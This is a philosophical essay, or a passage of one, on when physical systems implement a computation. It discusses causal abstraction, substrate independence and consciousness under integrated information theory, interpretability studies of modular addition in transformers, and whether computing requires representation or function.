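In 1992, Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle, the triangle's being red is a better cause to cite than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) reformulates proportionality and adds a notion of conditional irrelevance. Roughly, low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if, once we fix the high-level variable, changing them makes no difference to that effect. For example, if B1 is 1, the lamp behaves the same whether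 V5 is 20 volts or 24.

An exact transformation guarantees conditional irrelevance for every effect in the high-level model. If two low-level interventions $i$ and $j$ have the same translation, then

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(j)}) = \tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_j))$$

The guarantee doesn't cover effects that the model leaves out. A coil gives off 44% more heat at 24 volts than at 20, so we should cite the voltage to explain why the relay burned out.

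Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that proportionality can recommend explanations so abstract that they are nearly vacuous. For example, let Z be 1 if the input is one that lights the lamp and 0 otherwise. Z contains no unnecessary detail, but "the lamp lit because the input was one that lights it" is a useless explanation.

Defenders of the causal account have a good reply in this case. Z makes B1 irrelevant only if we change only the inputs. If we set B1 ourselves, the lamp changes while Z stays the same, so we need B1 in the model. We still don't need the exact value of V5, because it is irrelevant once we fix B1. The device that adds all four inputs has no B1 to set, so the objection is harder to answer there.

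### Timing, energy and breakdowns

The equality circuit doesn't specify how long each step takes. In *Beyond Formal Structure*, Miłkowski (2011) argues that a theory of implementation can't ignore such details, because cognitive scientists use them to find out which computation a brain performs. The classic experiments on mental rotation, for instance, used people's reaction times as evidence. A serial process and a parallel one can compute the same function but take different amounts of time.

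Miłkowski also describes a Turing machine built of steel and rubber, whose worn-out head tears the paper tape. We can't predict the tear from a formal description of the machine, yet we often learn what a system's parts do from breakdowns, as with brain injuries. His other example is a Linux laptop that emulates an old Macintosh running WordPerfect. The laptop can fail in a way that a real Macintosh can't, because it depends on an emulator.

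We can add such details to the high-level model. If C must be correct within a microsecond, a chip running the network may qualify, but ordinary relays are too slow. If we also include energy use, even two chips with the same layout may differ. Each added variable makes the claim more informative, but fewer systems satisfy it. Miłkowski is right that psychologists usually need to know more than whether two systems run the "same algorithm", but that is a reason to specify a richer model rather than give up on abstraction.

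### Substrate independence

Multiple realizability concerns the computation itself. Substrate independence is the further claim that some other property depends only on the computation. In symbols, a property $Q$ is substrate independent relative to a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ if every system $\mathcal{L}$ that implements $\mathcal{H}$ has the same value of $Q$:

$$Q(\mathcal{L}) = F(\mathcal{H})$$

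Causal abstraction can prove that a property is substrate independent only if the property is already part of the high-level model. The relays click and the network doesn't, so clicking isn't substrate independent. Responding to 1, 1, 0, 0 with an output that translates to C = 1, such as lighting up, is substrate independent, but only because the equality circuit already includes that answer.

The same gap appears in arguments about consciousness. Critics say that a simulated brain isn't conscious, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't make the computer windy. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that whether it is conscious depends on what determines consciousness. They prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal organization, any system with the same organization has the same conscious properties. They admit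 that the theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions, so their reply depends mostly on whether the premise is true and on what counts as the same organization.

They also give a version for systems that match only approximately. Suppose the organizations of a brain and a simulation differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and a difference in organization never produces a difference in experience more than $\lambda$ times as large. Then their experiences differ by less than $\lambda\varepsilon$. This bound is useful only if $\lambda$ is fairly small, and nobody has measured it. If tiny physical differences could have large effects on experience, even a very accurate simulation could have very different experiences from the brain.

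### A computer and the system it simulates

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a specific reason to doubt that consciousness is substrate independent in this sense. According to IIT, consciousness depends on a system's causal power over itself. A quantity called Φ measures how far that power exceeds what the system's parts have separately. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that, under IIT, performing the right computation is therefore not enough for consciousness.

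*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies IIT to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. One system in each pair is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other with full functional equivalence. The paper finds that, under IIT, the two can still differ in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. It concludes that a computer could simulate our behavior, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experiences.

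*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an ordinary computer would probably break down into many causally separate parts, whatever software it runs. But it allows that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. So the dispute is about which causal structure has to be the same, not about silicon.

An example from Kanai and Ma makes the difference clear. A device has two stored bits, x and y, and an input u. Its output is x, and at each step

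$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \;\mathrm{XOR}\; u_t$$

One version keeps the bits in two registers and overwrites them at each step. Another has a separate pair of gates for each step, up to some limit. Both output 0, 0, 1, 0 when they start from x = 0 and y = 0 and receive inputs 1, 0, 0. To hold y at 0, we fix one register in the first version but a different gate for each step in the second.

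The second version is purely feed-forward, since no signal returns to an earlier part. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), IIT gives every such system a Φ of 0, and a feed-forward system can reproduce any input-output function. IIT therefore implies that an unconscious system could reproduce any behavior of a conscious one.

Causal abstraction doesn't distinguish the two versions if we unroll the registers, as we did with the parity counter, because the resulting model has the same variables and mechanisms as the feed-forward version. Kanai and Ma's definition does distinguish them, because it requires a one-to-one match between the systems' permitted interventions, and fixing one register doesn't correspond to fixing any single gate. Kanai and Ma leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

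Chalmers's main argument that organization is what matters uses gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Your behavior stays the same, including what you say about your experiences. If those experiences faded, you would be badly mistaken about them and unable to notice. Chalmers finds this implausible. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to criticize IIT's denial that a digitally simulated brain is conscious.

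The argument is weaker against IIT than it first appears. Replacing each neuron with its own chip can preserve the connections between neurons, and IIT already allows that a silicon brain of this kind could be conscious. The argument challenges IIT if each chip is a small computer, or if all the chips' work is later moved onto one processor. IIT's defenders can then accept that experience changes without any change in what the person says, since they think experience depends on a system's physical causal structure rather than on the functions it performs. Someone who finds that incredible has a reason to reject IIT, but the reason doesn't come from causal abstraction.

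Kanai and Ma trace part of the disagreement to the choice of variables. Applications of IIT to computers usually take the hardware elements as the units, but a combination of elements might describe the system's own organization better. IIT also says that a system is conscious at only one level of detail. If that is wrong, a simulation might support experience at its own, coarser level, whether or not the hardware does. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that it is wrong.

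### Do separately trained networks share an algorithm?

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that multiple realization is much rarer than most philosophers assume. In their view, two systems count as different realizations only if their differences affect how they do the same thing. Replacing a relay's steel arm with an iron one wouldn't count. The relays and the network probably do count, but we designed them to match, so they show only that multiple realization is possible. Separately trained networks are better evidence of how often it happens unplanned, although they differ in design and weights, not in material.

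In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks usually placed the numbers around circles. The researchers described two ways to add numbers placed like this, which are easier to see on a 12-hour clock.

The clock algorithm adds angles. To add 10 and 3, it adds 300 degrees and 90 degrees and gets 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoints of 10 and 3, of 11 and 2, and of 12 and 1 all lie on one line through the center, and that line stands for the answer 1. The pizza algorithm fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the center, so a network needs several circles with the numbers in different orders.

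The algorithms also give different scores to a possible answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on a circle. Only the pizza score depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. In a network whose attention (the mechanism that combines information from different tokens) was constant, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the scores depended much less on the distance between $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn different algorithms.

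Two later papers disagree, in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of a more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles a method for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the groups leave only one. On this view, both the 2023 paper and its critics could be right, because they describe the networks at different levels.

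Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the lower-level difference too in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied 703 trained networks with one hidden layer and also examined two of Zhong and colleagues' own. The supposed clock network had the same disc-shaped pattern of activity as the pizza network, with two directions explaining over 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. The disc is a flattened version of that torus, so the researchers put both in one family.

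This is strong evidence that the 2023 paper exaggerated the difference. But the evidence comes mostly from the shapes of the networks' activity, and two networks could have similarly shaped activity and use it differently. Interchange interventions between the networks would be a more direct test.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, from March 2026, describes a way to compare networks without first working out their algorithms. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether two variants of one network resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the other network, where resemblance means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. Each of $n$ rounds runs this check once from each network's side. If $s$ counts how often the variants of the same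 network are at least as close, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks use different algorithms, variants of the same network should always be closer, so $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If the networks use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is close to 1.

The researchers first tested the method on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list and two counted. They made 100 variants of each algorithm.

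| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| among the sorting algorithms | 0.43 |
| sorting with counting | 0.01 |
| within each of two language model families, GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| GPT-2 with Pythia | 0.13 |

The last two rows come from the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes solve it with one circuit and Pythia models with another. The scores fit these findings, except that two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected.

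The score of 0.43 also shows why the level of abstraction matters, since it falls between "same" and "different" for four sorting programs that differ in their steps but share a broader strategy. The paper defines equivalence relative to a chosen level because a definition without one gives pathological results. If the level is so detailed that the description includes everything about a network, only that network implements it. The method compares activations using only linear maps, so it could miss an algorithm that two networks share but store in different non-linear forms.

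## Must the states of a computing system represent something?

The relay device and the small equality network share an algorithm whatever their inputs represent. A1 and A2 could stand for shapes, votes or nothing at all, and the interventions would still match. In their revised paper, Geiger and colleagues treat abstraction as sufficient for implementation, not just necessary, as long as the translation comes from a suitable class. Many philosophers think computation requires more than such an abstraction.

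### Computation and content

In 1975, Jerry Fodor wrote that there is "no computation without representation". A state represents something if the state is about that thing, as a map of Paris is about Paris. Shagrir, who defends a version of this semantic view, wants to explain why we say that laptops and brains compute but stomachs and hurricanes don't. A stomach has a causal structure, so a causal model of it will have abstractions, and the causal account doesn't obviously exclude it. Shagrir holds that a stomach doesn't compute because its states aren't about anything.

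Fodor used content only to separate systems that compute from systems that don't. Shagrir thinks content also helps determine which computation a system performs. His main argument uses a machine that adds. Its two gates, P and Q, receive the same two voltages, each low (L), medium (M) or high (H). P outputs H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. Q is the earlier three-level gate that implements both OR and exclusive OR.

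| Inputs | P, Q | If only H is 1 | If M and H are both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | L, L | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |
| H, L | M, H | 1, 0 → 0, 1 | 1, 0 → 1, 1 |
| H, M | M, H | 1, 0 → 0, 1 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| H, H | H, M | 1, 1 → 1, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |

If only H counts as 1, the two outputs are the digits of a binary sum, so the last row is 1 + 1 = 10. If M also counts as 1, both gates compute OR.

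Shagrir compares this machine with another that only adds. While people use both for addition, he argues, we would ignore the OR gates and say that the machines perform the same computation. If someone gave the three-level machine a job that depends on the OR gates, we would say that the machines compute different things. Nothing inside either machine has changed, so something else must determine which structure counts as the computation. Shagrir thinks it is content. If L and M both represent zero and H represents one, the machine is an adder. This depends only on which voltages have the same content, so we could replace zero and one with apples and oranges.

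Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that we have to look outside the machine but sees no need to mention content. If P controls an arm that moves when the output is H and otherwise stays still, that seems enough to make P an AND gate. Shagrir replies that the arm might move a little when the output is M. We would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving, which is the same problem. He allows that some wider description without content might solve it, but says nobody has shown that one does.

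Dimitri Coelho Mollo would instead identify the computation with the three-level table itself. Shagrir objects that a three-level device and a two-level device could then never perform the same computation, even if they were built as the same kind of sensor and did that job in the same way.

This argument threatens the causal account less than it seems to, because Shagrir agrees that a system can implement a formal structure without representing anything. He claims that computing takes more than implementing. On the causal account, the machine already implements both the adder and the pair of OR gates while lying unused on a bench, whereas on Shagrir's view it computes neither until its voltages represent something. We could decide between the two views by asking whether scientists lose anything if they say that the machine implements both structures and then ask which one explains its success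 at a given job. They don't seem to, since they would test the explanation with the same interventions either way.

### An elevator that doesn't move

In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla gives content a smaller role. He holds that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes the system, and that some models describe more than causal structure.

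In his parable, an architect orders an elevator that implements a model with four states: the door is open or closed, and the elevator is on the first or second floor. The engineer builds a box with the right buttons and a working door, but the box can't move. Where the elevator in the model would change floors, the box switches a red light on or off. The engineer points out that the box's causal structure matches the model's, and the architect fires him.

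Rescorla rejects the semantic view as a general claim because an ordinary elevator's states don't represent anything. But he thinks some models specify states by what those states represent. One is a textbook machine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly dividing and keeping the remainder. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Each machine divides "115" by "20" and stores "15" as the remainder.

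| Society | "115" | "20" | Correct remainder | "15" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base 10 | 115 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| base 13 | 187 | 26 | 5 | 18 |

On Rescorla's view, only the base-10 machine implements the textbook model, even though the machines have the same causal structure.

A causal theorist can disagree about the base-13 machine, because the definition of abstraction allows us to map "115" to the number 115 wherever the machine is. Under that map, the machine finds the right remainder and its users misread it. The dispute is then about whether the map must match how people use the machine. It should if we want to explain why the users get wrong answers, but it doesn't have to if we only want to predict which digits the machine will store.

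Rescorla's view also excludes some trivial implementations. Searle's wall can't implement the elevator model, because it can't travel between floors. But this doesn't help with models whose states are purely abstract, so for those Rescorla relies on the same kinds of restrictions on maps that other philosophers have proposed. He also allows that there may be two useful notions of implementation, his own and one based on causal structure alone.

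### Getting content from causal role

Geiger and colleagues suggest that a part of a system can represent something because of its role in an algorithm. They use three conditions for representation that Jacqueline Harding summarized in 2023. If A1 and A2 describe two shapes, and A3 and A4 describe two faces (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown), then B2 should represent whether the faces have the same expression.

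The information condition requires B2 to carry information about whether the expressions match. It does, because in an undisturbed run B2 is 1 exactly when they match. The use condition requires the system to use that information for its task, and C depends on B2. The misrepresentation condition requires that B2 could be wrong. An intervention can make it wrong by setting it to 0 when the shapes match and both faces smile.

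| Change on input 1, 1, 1, 1 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set B2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| set B1 and B2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, B2 misrepresents two smiling faces as different, and the circuit gives the wrong answer. In the third row, B1 is also wrong, and the two errors cancel. In the small equality network, H3 and H4 together would inherit B2's content.

We caused these errors ourselves, though, and errors that arise naturally are harder to identify. Suppose a trained network compares many expressions correctly but always treats a smile and a smirk as the same. We would probably say it misrepresents this pair. But we could also describe it with a different algorithm, in which B2 is 1 if the expressions match or if one is a smile and the other a smirk. This algorithm fits the network perfectly, so under this description B2 is never wrong.

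Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require a reason to prefer a less accurate algorithm. One possible reason is that simpler algorithms may be better for prediction. Another is that the larger system may treat the network's answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the related point that if activity in a brain area is the same for a face and a face-like object, we can call that a misrepresentation only after assuming something about the task or about the format in which the rest of the brain can use the information.

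Others don't think the misrepresentation condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* omits it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success and failure. It also objects that Harding's conditions depend on a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for determining when a language model has something like a belief.

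### Are the conditions too easy to meet?

The circuit with the idle comparison D1 is a good test. Under the earlier translation, in which B2 is 1 if D1 equals D2, B2 carries perfect information about whether the faces match. If we set B2 to the wrong value, the output is wrong too. So this circuit appears to represent whether the faces match, even though it never compares them in a separate step.

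Geiger and colleagues accept that the vehicles, the things that carry content, become very abstract in such a circuit. They argue that the vehicle for "the two shapes are the same" can't simply be a set of states, and that we have to identify it partly by the complex operations that would put the circuit into the corresponding condition.

But it is doubtful that the circuit meets the use condition. D2 gives the final answer, but on its own it carries no information about the faces. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the faces match in half of the runs in which D2 is 1. Finding out whether they match requires comparing D2 with D1, which nothing in the circuit does. *Use and usability* suggests a stricter standard for brains, under which information that a hypothetical decoder could read may not count as a representation if it never reaches other parts of the system. The ordinary equality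 circuit meets that standard, but this circuit does not.

Without such a standard, the triviality theorem also applies to representational content. A network that meets the theorem's assumptions would represent B1, B2, the identity of the first object, and anything else that some successful algorithm for the task keeps track of.

If content comes from causal role, we can't use it to exclude strange maps, because we need a map before we can work out what a state represents. We would need an independent source of content or some other limit, such as requiring the states that carry content to keep the same causal role on new inputs.

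### What the inputs are about

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and what an internal state represents depends largely on that content. If we connected A3 and A4 to a device that reads coins, B2 would represent whether two coins match, although nothing inside the circuit would have changed.

Adding a face and a camera to the causal model wouldn't be enough to explain the inputs' content. A3 would then depend on the face, but also on the light entering the lens and the pattern of charge on the camera's sensor. All three would be causes of A3, and we couldn't determine from the model which one A3 is about.

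Philosophers have tried to explain content in terms of causes, structural resemblance, and functions that arise through evolution or learning. Shagrir thinks that no such theory is fully satisfactory for mental content, and that different kinds of computing system may need different theories. A laptop's states may get their content from its users. If a brain's states also got their content from users, we would again face Sprevak's worry that computational explanations of the mind presuppose a mind.

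### Function and physics

Piccinini's mechanistic account requires a computing system to have a function, but doesn't require its states to represent anything. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to compute, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. Computing means manipulating states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the system is made of.

Suppose a landslide in a scrapyard happens to connect six relays and a lamp in the same way as our equality device. On the causal account, the result implements the equality circuit, but on the mechanistic account it doesn't compute, because it has no function. Now suppose a factory-made device has a relay stuck in one position. On the mechanistic account, it still has the function of testing for equality and is failing at it. From the causal account alone, we can conclude only that it no longer implements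 that circuit.

The answer depends on whether we need a standard of correctness. If we only want to predict what the devices will do, the scrapyard device and a working factory-made one are equally good equality circuits. But to say that a damaged brain circuit is miscalculating, we need to know what it is supposed to calculate. A function could also give us the missing reason for saying that the network is wrong about the smile and the smirk.

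In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini add physical conditions on the map. Their robust mapping account first describes the system in terms of physical theory. Its central condition is that the physical states carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states we map them to. A system that meets all the conditions has the "physical signature" of the computation, whether or not its function is to compute. Anderson and Piccinini regard the two accounts as complementary, since a mechanism can fulfil the function of performing a computation only if it has that computation's signature.

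The robust mapping account is likely to disagree with a causal account that allows every map about the relabelled network from the triviality proof. On input 1, 1, 0, 1, the values of B1 and B2 show that the shapes match and the faces don't, which leaves four possible inputs. The hidden state identifies which of the four it was, so it seems to carry too much information. But the extra information would disappear if we grouped the four corresponding hidden states into a single physical state, as engineers do with a range of voltages. We can't simply ban grouping, because the small equality network needs it too, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) both stand for B1 = 0. The robust mapping account therefore excludes the relabelled network only if physics gives us an independent reason to reject that grouping.

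### Explanation without a definition

*How Computation Explains* (Richmond, 2022) argues that we can understand why computational explanations work without saying what makes something a computer. Scientists often borrow tools from other fields. They have modelled traffic jams with fluid dynamics, and hospital teams have used the methods of Formula 1 pit crews to hand over patients after surgery. We can understand why the pit crews' methods help in hospitals without a theory of what makes something a racing car.

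According to Richmond, computer science gives cognitive scientists a language for describing causal structures in the brain and concepts for asking how those structures produce behavior. The triviality arguments don't matter on this view, because an explanation can succeed without the brain meeting any definition of a computer. He also avoids relying on a definition in *Computational Externalism*, when he asks whether a brain's computational properties depend on its environment. Egan takes a similar view of content in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector if describing it that way captures the causal organization behind an ability.

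The causal theorist has to say whether the circuit with the idle comparison implements the equality algorithm, and the answer depends on which translations count. Richmond can say that the algorithm is a poor guide to the circuit's causal structure without deciding whether the circuit implements it. That answer is enough if we only want an explanation, but not if having a mind depends on implementing the right computation.

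In practice, the two approaches can lead to the same experiments. Richmond mentions two rival accounts of color vision, in which the brain either adds or contrasts the signals from different cone cells in the eye. These accounts describe different causal structures, so neuroscientists could test them by intervening on the signals, without settling whether the brain is a computer.
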